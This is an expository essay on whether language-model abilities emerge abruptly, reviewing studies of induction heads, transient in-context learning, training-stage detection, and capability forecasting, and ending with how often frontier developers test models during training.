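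There were five possible labels, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy first levelled off at 50%, when the model was already using the context to choose between the two labels in the prompt but had not learned to match the pictures. Accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree, and their contributions added up. The strongest could get about 98% of answers right by itself, but the other seven together did about as well. This redundancy doesn't explain the jump, because a model with only one working head in that layer also improved suddenly, just later.

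The explanation seems to lie in the parts of a single induction circuit. Singh and colleagues identified three parts, which bring forward information about the previous token, match it to the current token, and copy the answer. They fixed some parts in their finished form from the start of training and watched how the model learned the rest. When only copying was left to learn, the model learned it smoothly. When only matching was left, the model learned it much more smoothly than it otherwise did.

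A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, each with a target of 1, and suppose that the circuit works only as well as their product:

loss = ½(1 − abc)²

Training changes each strength at a rate equal to the slope of the loss. For a, that rate is (1 − abc) × bc. If b and c are both 0.1, improving a does almost nothing for the loss, so a hardly changes. When all three start at 0.1, they develop like this:

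| Time | Strength of each part | Strength of the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.8% |
| 8.1 | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| 8.9 | 0.70 | 34% |
| 9.5 | 0.90 | 73% |

The circuit stays below 1% for half of this time and later climbs from 12.5% to 73% in 1.4 units. If b and c are already finished, learning a brings the circuit to 73% in only about 1.2 units, and improvement is fastest at the start. The parts improve gradually only when the model learns them separately, because when it learns them together, each makes the others more useful and they all speed up.

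Here the changes happen together, though no single event causes them. In the percolation model, the threshold depended on how much of the data's structure the model had seen, but here the delay occurs because each part is useless on its own. There is also no second stable state, because three small positive strengths will always keep growing, however slowly. If real induction heads form this way, we should expect a sudden jump but no hysteresis.

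Singh and colleagues also found that more kinds of character made matching harder to learn without affecting copying, while more labels made copying harder to learn without affecting matching. Both changes delayed the overall jump, so two similar delays could have different causes.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method, using a minimal transformer with 19 adjustable quantities. Three grew large, and their roles were to look at the preceding item, find the match and output its label. When the researchers removed the other 16, the induction head still emerged, slightly sooner. These models and tasks are far simpler than ordinary language training, so the account is a plausible but unproven explanation of Olsson and colleagues' window.

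### When in-context learning fades

In-context learning can disappear with further training, unlike children's understanding that liquid is conserved, which normally lasts. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found this disappearance in models trained on artificial data. The models could get the right answer either by using examples in the prompt or by remembering the answer from training. They first relied on the prompt, then gradually switched to memory. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss curve didn't show that in-context learning was fading.

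*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simplified model that chooses between using the prompt and using what it memorized in training. According to *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), the prompt is at first more useful than memory for classes that rarely appear in training. As the model sees more examples of a class, its memory becomes more accurate, and it relies on that instead. This shift resembles Siegler's overlapping waves more than Piaget's staircase.

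The artificial tasks may exaggerate the fading. Ordinary text keeps introducing new names and phrases, which no model can have memorized, so copying from the context stays useful. Olsson and colleagues' score remained near 0.4 to the end of training. The fading shows that in-context learning isn't an inevitable and permanent stage of every transformer, but it doesn't show that large language models usually lose it.

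In-context learning can also develop in more than one step. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers trained on sequences in which each token's probability depended on the one before, with a new set of probabilities for every sequence. At first the models guessed uniformly. They then learned to predict from how often each token had appeared in the sequence so far, and later switched rapidly to the correct method of counting which token followed which. The simpler method seemed to delay the learning of the correct one.

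### Stages drawn from the geometry of the loss

All of these studies started with an ability and looked for its onset. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried to find stages without first choosing which abilities to look for. They used the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains a model's weights.

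Imagine all the settings of the weights near a minimum of the loss where the loss is at most ε higher than at the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. For a model with two weights, x and y, cutting ε to a hundredth has these effects:

| Extra loss near the minimum | Remaining volume | λ |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1/100 | 1 |
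| x² | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | about 1/3 | 1/4 |

In the last two rows, y can change freely without affecting the loss. A low coefficient means that many changes to the weights barely raise the loss, so the model is simpler in this sense than its number of weights suggests. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ by making small random changes to each checkpoint's weights and measuring how much the loss rose on average. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum, which a model in training has not reached, but the estimates were stable.

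They placed a boundary wherever the coefficient leveled off. A two-layer language model with about 3 million weights went through five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Matching change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Uses position and learns common short phrases |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
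| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | None found |

The coefficient isn't mathematically tied to where the heads attend, so the two could have changed at different times. Independent runs also gave similar divisions. But the researchers drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes to match, so some matches may be chance. The boundaries are also partly a matter of judgment, because Hoogland and colleagues accepted points where the coefficient's curve was nearly flat as well as true peaks and troughs, and how flat the curve looks depends on the axes.

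The fifth stage is a useful check on the method because it covers about two thirds of training, yet the researchers found no significant change in behavior or structure during it. The stage may exist only in the geometry, or they may not have measured the right thing. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, later found some evidence for the second explanation in the same model. They measured how each attention head's effect on the overall loss was related to its effect on individual tokens, and mapped tokens with similar profiles close together. Blank spaces that followed other blank spaces formed a group that was still changing position during the fifth stage. The model may have been developing a way to count spaces. But they couldn't identify the mechanism, and such maps can distort distances, so the stage still lacks a matching change in behavior.

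The change that looked like a single event to Olsson and colleagues is spread over several stages in this model. The heads of the future induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before this was measurable in attention patterns or outputs. Wang and colleagues report that the connection strengthened gradually from about step 2,000 and faster from about step 8,500, while the induction-head score and the in-context score changed mostly in the fourth stage. The visible abilities therefore appeared at roughly the same time, but the mechanism had been forming for thousands of steps. Someone who knew what to measure could have anticipated the change, as with the progress measures for grokking.

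### Suppressing a structure to test its role

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied grammar in BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads come to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers measured this structure by how well the attention patterns recovered the grammar of newspaper sentences. They measured grammatical ability by how often the model gave the acceptable sentence in a pair a higher probability than the unacceptable one.

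The two measures use different sentences and different parts of the model's output, so a change in one did not have to appear in the other. The attention structure appeared abruptly around step 20,000, at the start of a steep drop in the loss, and grammatical ability improved sharply later in the same drop. The two changes were less concurrent than psychologists asked for, but the delay is compatible with the first having caused the second.

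Chen and colleagues defined the date of each change as the point where the curve accelerated most:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the score, t is the training step and Δ is a fixed interval. As with Kangaslahti and colleagues' hidden breakthroughs, the date depends on the measurement scale. The changes did remain when the researchers used continuous metrics or replaced training steps with the size of the weights, so strict scoring was not the cause.

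They then added a term to the training loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table shows averages over three seeds at step 100,000. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar test.

| Treatment of the structure | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

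Penalizing the structure throughout training prevented the sharp improvement in grammar rather than delaying it, so the structure seems to help models acquire grammar at the usual time. But the penalized models still scored well above chance, so they had presumably found other ways to judge many of the sentences. The 7-point difference is also only about twice its standard error. Rewarding the structure didn't improve grammar, and among ordinary runs with different seeds, those with more structure didn't reliably produce better models.

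The penalty may also have discouraged attention to nearby words for any purpose, because grammatically related words are often close together. Chen and colleagues compare the effect to treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Penalizing attention to equally close but unrelated words would show how much of the damage came specifically from losing grammar.

More surprisingly, the effect depended on how long the penalty lasted. After a brief penalty, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly. A longer penalty delayed and weakened it, and after a still longer one it never appeared clearly. By then the models had adopted another strategy, which emerged at around step 6,000 when the penalty suppressed the structure. Models with the same training objective could therefore end up in different states because of their history. This suggests hysteresis, but the researchers didn't test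 whether a penalty applied after the structure had formed would remove it, and models with a long penalty might have recovered with more training.

### Breaks that arithmetic ties together

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim most explicitly that several changes happen at once. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. Between about steps 230 and 250, several statistics of its writing changed together, with nothing unusual in the loss. The average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 characters toward 2.5, the variety of misspelled words peaked, and the spacing of correct and incorrect words changed. Hong and Hong argue that so many independent measures can't all be artifacts.

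The measures aren't independent, because they all come from the same generated text. Two of the main ones are tied even more closely. Hong and Hong divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and calculated

D = variance of the count / average count

D would be about 1 for rare, independent random events, and a lower value means the counts are more regular. Early in training, D was near 1 for correct words and low for incorrect ones. Later this reversed, which the researchers interpret as a reorganization of the model's writing.

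But every word is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts always add up to 21 and must have the same variance. If each word independently has a probability p of being correct, then

D for correct words = 21p(1 − p) / 21p = 1 − p

D for incorrect words = 21p(1 − p) / 21(1 − p) = p

The values are 0.9 and 0.1 when 10% of words are correct, and 0.1 and 0.9 when 90% are. The exchange that Hong and Hong describe would happen in any model whose spelling improved, however slowly. Their other main statistic, the distance of each count from a Poisson distribution (the pattern that rare random events follow), would also depend only on p in this case.

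The arithmetic doesn't explain why the changes bunched around step 240, or why D for correct words briefly moved back toward 1. A temporary fall in the share of correct words could cause that reversal. Hong and Hong say the model made more errors at this point, but they counted distinct misspellings. A model that stops repeating "th" and tries many other fragments can make more kinds of error without making more errors overall. They also describe the text generation as greedy, meaning that the model always chose the most probable character. A tiny change in probability could then alter the text abruptly, as with multiple-choice answers.

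A simple check would be to shuffle the generated words before dividing them into windows. This keeps the share of correct words but destroys any pattern in their order, so if the curves for D stayed the same, D would be measuring little more than how well the model spells.

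## An evaluation design that could settle the question

Shuffling the words would check only one measure in one experiment. To decide between the three positions, researchers need a series of tests on a single ability, each ruling out an explanation that the earlier ones left open. Bi and colleagues studied grokking this way. Their case for a transition would have failed if the curves hadn't sharpened on larger clocks, if the crossings had drifted, or if the fluctuations had leveled off.

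Carrying in addition suits such a study because the mistakes are informative. A model that adds each column correctly but never carries will answer 47 + 38 with 75 instead of 85.

### A rehearsal on learners with known answers

The researchers should first try the whole analysis on simulated learners whose nature they already know.

| Simulated learner | How it learns | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
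| Gradual | Accuracy per token rises smoothly, but only perfect answers count | Continuous |
| Gradual but varied | Runs differ widely along one bell curve of log-odds | Continuous, one group |
| Steep | x changes at the rate b − x³ while b slowly rises | Continuous |
| Two-state | x changes at the rate b + 3x − x³ while b slowly rises | Discontinuous |
| Many skills | 1,000 skills switch on at different times | Many small jumps |

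The steep learner follows the cusp equation with a = 0, and the two-state learner follows it with a = 3. With a little random noise, their learning curves look very similar, so they are a good test of the later steps.

One person should generate the data and another should analyze it without knowing which learner produced it. If the analysis finds no discontinuity in 100 simulated studies of continuous learners, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The analysis must also recognize most of the two-state learners, because an analysis that never found a discontinuity would have no false positives either.

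The evaluation could then use two real networks. Singh and colleagues' transformer learned copying smoothly once they held the rest of its induction circuit fixed, and Ersoy and Wiesner could calculate the two stable states of their 170-weight network. Schapiro and McClelland's extended network would be a poor choice because researchers could reasonably disagree about the correct verdict.

### Scores and attempts chosen in advance

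Before training begins, the researchers write down the test problems, which all require a carry, and keep them out of the training data. They also commit to three scores:

- exact match
- the log-probability of the right answer
- the log-odds of the right answer against the no-carry answer, such as ln(p(85)/p(75))

This prevents anyone from finding or removing a jump by trying scores until one gives the desired result. The third score also shows whether the model is learning to carry or only to write plausible numbers.

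The evaluation also needs a fixed rule for dating the jump. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, first dated an ability from the moment a run reached half of its own highest score, but one unusual score late in a Pythia run made that rule unreliable. Howe then switched to an absolute standard, an advantage of 2 nats on two tests in a row. A nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms, and an advantage of 2 nats means about 7.4 times the probability.

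The number of attempts matters most when scores are low. Suppose exact match rises from 0.1% to 0.3% between two checkpoints. With 1,000 attempts per checkpoint, the researchers would expect one success at the first and three at the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000, they would expect 10 and 30, a difference of about three standard errors. If they spread the 10,000 attempts over 500 problems, with 20 tries at each, they could also tell whether a model that scores 50% solves every problem about half the time or solves half the problems every time.

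### Closely spaced checkpoints

A pilot run with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps might show the ability appearing between steps 6,000 and 7,000. The researchers would then restart from step 5,000, with the same data in the same order, and save a checkpoint every 20 steps.

If exact match climbs steadily by 80 points over 200 steps, checkpoints 40 steps apart differ by 16 points, those 20 apart by 8, and those 10 apart by 4. A gap that keeps shrinking like this came from sparse sampling. Closely spaced checkpoints also show whether different kinds of problems improve together or one after another.

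However, it can't rule out two stable states. Training changes the weights in small steps, so nearly every gap will close if the checkpoints are close enough, even when a model moves from one stable state to another.

### How many seeds

If a share q of training runs succeed, the chance that n runs include at least one success and one failure is

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.5, five runs give a 94% chance of seeing at least one run of each kind, and six give 97%. We can learn little about how the groups differ from one run of each, so the table also gives the number of runs needed for at least five of each.

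| Share of runs that succeed | Runs for at least one of each | Runs for at least five of each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 17 |
| 25% | 11 | 34 |
| 10% | 29 | 89 |
| 5% | 59 | 181 |

All of these give at least a 95% chance, and the same numbers apply if failure is the rare outcome instead of success. They are for one model size, so a study of five sizes with 29 runs each would need 145 runs.

Training models of each size with many seeds would rule out a jump between two sizes that came from one lucky run. The researchers should look at the whole distribution of scores at each size, not just the average. They could measure how far each size's distribution is from that of the largest models, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* did.

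Some failures may only be slow learners. Training the failed runs five times as long would show how many of them catch up.

### Comparing one group with two

The researchers then fit three explanations to half of the runs and check which one best predicts the other half. The first is that all runs have the same ability at a given point in training, the second is that their log-odds of a correct answer follow one bell curve of any width, and the third is that they form two separate groups. The second is essential because a wide bell curve in log-odds can produce two humps in accuracy even if there is only one kind of run.

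A fast continuous change would also leave the middle almost empty, so an almost empty middle isn't enough to establish two groups. Suppose each run takes 100 steps to go from failure to success, and the runs begin this change at times spread evenly over 2,000 steps. At any moment in that period, about 5% of the runs, or one or two out of 29, will be partway through.

Errors can show which rule a run follows, as they did when models learned to form questions. If the runs in the lower group consistently answer 75 to 47 + 38, they are following a different rule, such as adding without carrying. That would be evidence of a change of kind, but not of two stable states.

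### Approaching the threshold from both sides

To look for two stable states, researchers have to change the conditions and then reverse the change, and it isn't obvious how to do the second step with a language model. They have to continue from the model's current weights as they return the conditions to what they were, because loading an earlier checkpoint would only restore the old weights.

| What changes | Upward | Downward | Main risk |
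|---|---|---|---|
| Share of addition in the training data | Raise it from 0% to 10% | Lower it from 10% to 0% | Ordinary forgetting |
| Penalty on large weights | Relax it | Tighten it | Damage to every skill |
| Only the starting point | Start without the ability | Start with the ability | Stopping too early |

The last and simplest method is to take one checkpoint that can carry digits when adding and one that can't, and continue training both on the same data under the same conditions. If they end up with the same score, there is no sign of two stable states under those conditions. If their scores stay different, researchers can gradually change the share of addition in the training data to find the two switching points.

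Researchers must also vary how long they train at each data share. Suppose a model gains the ability when addition makes up 7% of the data and loses it when the share falls to 3%, with 1,000 training steps at each level. If the two points move to 5.2% and 4.8% with 10,000 steps, most of the gap came from slow learning and slow forgetting. If they hardly move, the evidence for hysteresis is much stronger. A slowly shrinking gap is harder to interpret, because the randomness of training can eventually push a model out of a stable state. Measuring a second skill that no one expects to jump would show how much of the lost ability is due to ordinary forgetting.

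Visser and Speekenbrink offer a way to estimate the switching points from noisy data. In their hidden Markov model, the probability of being in the upper state at the next observation is

1 / (1 + e^(−(c + dz)))

where z is the condition that the experimenter changes, and c and d have different values depending on the learner's current state. The probability is one half when z = −c/d. For the person who had to recognize words, z was how heavily the rewards favored accuracy over speed. This person switched from guessing to careful answers at z = 0.46 and back to guessing at 0.21. Forcing the two points to be equal made the model fit much worse, with a chi-squared statistic of 52.4 where 3.8 would have been significant. The estimate used 439 trials in which the rewards rose and fell repeatedly, so a language model would probably need several sweeps as well.

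Hysteresis is not defined for models trained separately at different sizes. A model with 70 billion weights doesn't inherit anything from one with 7 billion, so testing the models from smallest to largest gives the same scores as testing them in reverse. Researchers could define hysteresis for a single trained model by adding weights until it gains the ability, then removing weights until it loses the ability, with further training at each size. The result would show whether a model's history matters as its size changes, but not that the jump on an ordinary plot of separate models has two switching points.

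### Interfering with the mechanism

Two things that change together may have a common cause, so the next step is to alter the suspected mechanism, as the smeared-key test did for induction heads. For carrying, researchers could train the model to write its answers backward. It should then learn to carry earlier, because it would write the ones digit before the tens digit that depends on the carry. Other models could be trained without sums that require a carry, and these should never learn to carry. Control models would be trained with an equal number of no-carry sums removed instead.

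The researchers should say in advance which internal components they expect to matter and how much removing them should lower the score. Barez and colleagues cite recent work that calls for interpretability research to make reproducible, falsifiable claims. An account of carrying fails if blocking the mechanism it proposes leaves the jump unchanged.

Howe's blocked runs show why such controls are necessary. Howe wanted to use the previous-token head, which normally forms before an induction head, as a warning that a model was about to learn copying. The warning never appeared in 15 blocked runs, which could not learn copying because the data had no repetition or the model had only one layer. But it appeared in all ten blocked runs in a second artificial language, where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring a slight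 improvement in copying at the same test.

### Forecasting when copying will appear

Howe's study is also the best recent test of whether researchers can predict a jump within a run. Howe trained 30 transformers that differed only in their seed and learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head passed a fixed level about 975 steps earlier, or roughly 15% of the time it took to learn copying. Howe used half of the runs to set the margin of error, then predicted when each of the other 15 would learn to copy, to within a window of about 300 steps. All 15 predictions were correct. Guessing the full range of 5,650 to 7,400 would also have been right every time, but the forecast window was about six times narrower.

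The training loss ranked the runs just as accurately but gave only about 50 steps of warning, so a forecaster who reports only a correlation could make a late detection look like a prediction.

Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new runs. It was right for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten in a different language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the warning and the jump, so a fixed number of steps doesn't always work. Across 80 runs, the ratio was steadier:

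time of the jump ≈ 1.19 × time of the warning

Howe predicted that the ratio would be between 1.11 and 1.36 at a new learning rate, and it was in all five runs. Five successes out of five are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The method also requires a known precursor, and nobody has identified one for most of the abilities that worry developers.

One of Howe's failures is a reason to make forecasts before the data exist. A measure of a network's internal activity seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before grokking, but it failed on new runs. It had mostly detected the changes the researcher made to speed up or delay grokking, not signs that grokking was near.

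Predicting the date in each run is harder than predicting it for a training setup. By Howe's account, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) use batch size, context length and statistics of the text to predict when induction heads will form, but their equation gives the same date for every seed.

### Forecasting from weaker models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when stronger models would leave chance, using only weaker ones that performed at or close to it. They fine-tuned the weaker models, meaning that they trained them further on examples of one task. More examples made the ability appear at a higher pretraining loss, that is, in weaker models. They described the scores with

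score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

where B is the score before the ability appears, A is the rate of improvement after that, L is the model's pretraining loss and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They assumed that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D as

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. They fitted this curve to results with hundreds or thousands of examples and extended it down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

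For the four tasks below, they fitted the curve only to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within a generous 0.1 nats of the true threshold loss. In a separate forecast for Llama 2, they equated an improvement of 0.15 nats with growing from 70 billion weights to about 325 billion. At that rate, 0.1 nats would correspond to more than doubling a model's size, about as much as the entire lead on the last two tasks. The rate may differ for smaller models, and their forecasts from all the 3-billion-weight checkpoints came well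 within the margin. On GSM8K, though, one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

The Llama 2 forecast was that the ability to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The researchers had no larger model to check this on.

This is good evidence that a flat score can hide a predictable threshold. It doesn't show what kind of threshold it is, because fine-tuning might reveal an ability that the weaker model already had or speed up a change that hadn't yet happened. Snell and colleagues don't determine which. They also note that OpenAI had forecast performance with up to 1,000 times more compute, but only for abilities where models already scored above chance.

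More recent methods mostly improve on earlier ones by extrapolating a better quantity. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes rBridge, which measures a small model's loss on a stronger model's written reasoning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead estimates the highest score that models with a given amount of pretraining compute are likely to reach after further training. That is a sensible target for safety because a dangerous ability matters even if only the best-trained models have it.

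Forecasts would do more to decide between the positions if supporters of each had to make their own. Supporters of the metric explanation would forecast performance on carrying by extrapolating per-token accuracy and calculating exact match from it. Those who believe in a threshold would predict the loss at which the log-odds against the no-carry answer should start to rise. Those who expect many small jumps would use the frequency of carries in the training data to predict when the model will learn the skill. In the simplest version of their theory, halving that frequency should double the learning time. All three groups should publish their forecasts before the runs start.

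### What each position predicts

| Step | Metric artifact | Real threshold | Many small jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several scores | Only strict scores jump | Continuous scores also stay flat, then rise | Scores for single skills jump, but the average rises smoothly |
| Many attempts | Rare successes increase steadily | Success stays at its baseline until the threshold | Some kinds of problem switch early, others late |
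| Close checkpoints | Token accuracy improves throughout | The rise begins at about the same loss in models of different sizes | Different skills switch at different times |
| Many seeds | Similar runs at each size | A shared starting point, or two groups nearby | Individual skills switch at different times across runs |
| Group comparison | One group fits | Two groups fit better if there are two stable states | Two groups for a skill, one for the total |
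| Both directions | Same path up and down | Different switching points if there are two stable states | Single skills may differ, with no large switch in the total |
| Altered mechanism | Exact match moves as token accuracy predicts | The whole jump moves or disappears | Only problems that need the skill change |
| Forecast | Token accuracy predicts the score | A threshold loss predicts the start | Frequency in the data predicts the date |

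Each position should also name the results that would prove it wrong for this ability.

| Position | Results that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Metric artifact | A continuous score stays flat despite many attempts, then rises; or two groups of runs remain that no single wide group can explain |
| Real threshold | Successes increase steadily through the supposedly flat stretch, and their early growth predicts the rest |
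| Many small jumps | Single problems improve gradually at every checkpoint spacing; or unrelated skills always switch together |

Failing to find hysteresis would rule out only a threshold with two stable states. The percolation model, for example, has a threshold but predicts a continuous rise after it. The positions can also each be right about different scores from the same model. A model might learn to carry digits suddenly, and at a different time from other skills, while exact-match scoring makes its overall improvement look sharper than it is. A result on carrying would therefore not settle what happened on MMLU.

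### What outsiders can test

Researchers can run the entire design on small models. Howe trained 118 small language models on one consumer graphics card, and adding more seeds mostly means waiting longer for the training runs to finish.

Public checkpoints allow tests on larger models, but there are gaps between them. In the five sets of Pythia checkpoints that Howe examined, copying appeared between the checkpoint at 1.07 billion tokens and the next at 2.1 billion. Ten seeds per size don't help predict when individual runs will acquire an ability if all ten acquire it between the same two checkpoints. Ten seeds are also too few to study rare outcomes. If each run has a one in ten chance of success, ten runs have only a 65% chance of including both a success and a failure.

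OLMo 2 has a similar gap. Howe found that at 1 billion tokens the model's previous-token head had formed but copying was still absent. Copying had appeared by the next checkpoint in the comparison, at 21 billion tokens. Checkpoint spacing also matters for abilities that appear late. Rivière and colleagues spaced their checkpoints evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the gaps were widest near the end of each training phase, where the larger models began to succeed at false-belief tasks. A second round of tests on closely spaced late checkpoints would fill this gap with little extra work. If the developer has also published the data and training code, outsiders can continue training from a checkpoint and carry out the two-direction and mechanism tests.

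At the frontier, outsiders usually see one finished run per model. They can choose scores and write new problems in advance, make many attempts, publish forecasts before a release, and compare models on pairs of tasks with state-trace analysis. But they can't tell how much of the run's result was due to chance. A single successful run is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Howe adds that frontier laboratories have no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. Reinitializing part of a finished model would give them more runs with little extra compute, but those runs would not be independent.

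Developers could still do much more than outsiders. They can save frequent checkpoints, examine the model's internal workings, and train dozens of smaller versions before the large one. Whether they test during training depends largely on their own safety policies.

### How often developers must test

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine company policies that address how often to evaluate models. Not all of them tie testing to training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute combined with improvements in method) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

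Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) schedules risk reports mainly by calendar. Anthropic promises a risk report on its models every three to six months, with separate analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that one in internal use poses significantly greater risks. The section on timing gives no interval in training steps or compute. Models can improve a lot within a few months. By Cotra's figures, two Claude models released only two and a half months apart differed more than twofold in time horizon.

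OpenAI tests models before deployment. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including development, which permits tests during training but doesn't set a schedule. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to add safeguards during development if a model reaches Critical, the level for the most dangerous abilities, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI can add them in time only if it tests before training ends.

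A schedule based on training compute alone would also miss some changes. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* points out that models can now improve without a major new training run, and describes automated tests that can keep up with more frequent improvements. Google DeepMind (2025) uses what it calls early-warning evaluations and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

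OpenAI has since greatly increased its monitoring during training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Automated detectors now check every token that its stronger models generate when they use tools in reinforcement learning. This monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the activity it covers. The detectors look for dangerous actions, not the first signs of a new ability, but they show that a developer can measure a model very frequently during training when it considers the risk serious enough.

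Howe's ratio gives a rough idea of how often to test for an ability. If a jump comes at 1.19 times the training time of its warning, the interval between tests can't grow by more than that factor without risking a jump before anyone sees the warning. Since

1.19⁸ ≈ 4

a developer would need about eight tests over each fourfold increase in training compute within a run. A single test per fourfold increase would usually miss the warning. Snell and colleagues' forecasts didn't reliably reach that far ahead either. Howe's ratio comes from one ability in small models, and a developer would have to measure it again for any other ability it wanted to monitor.
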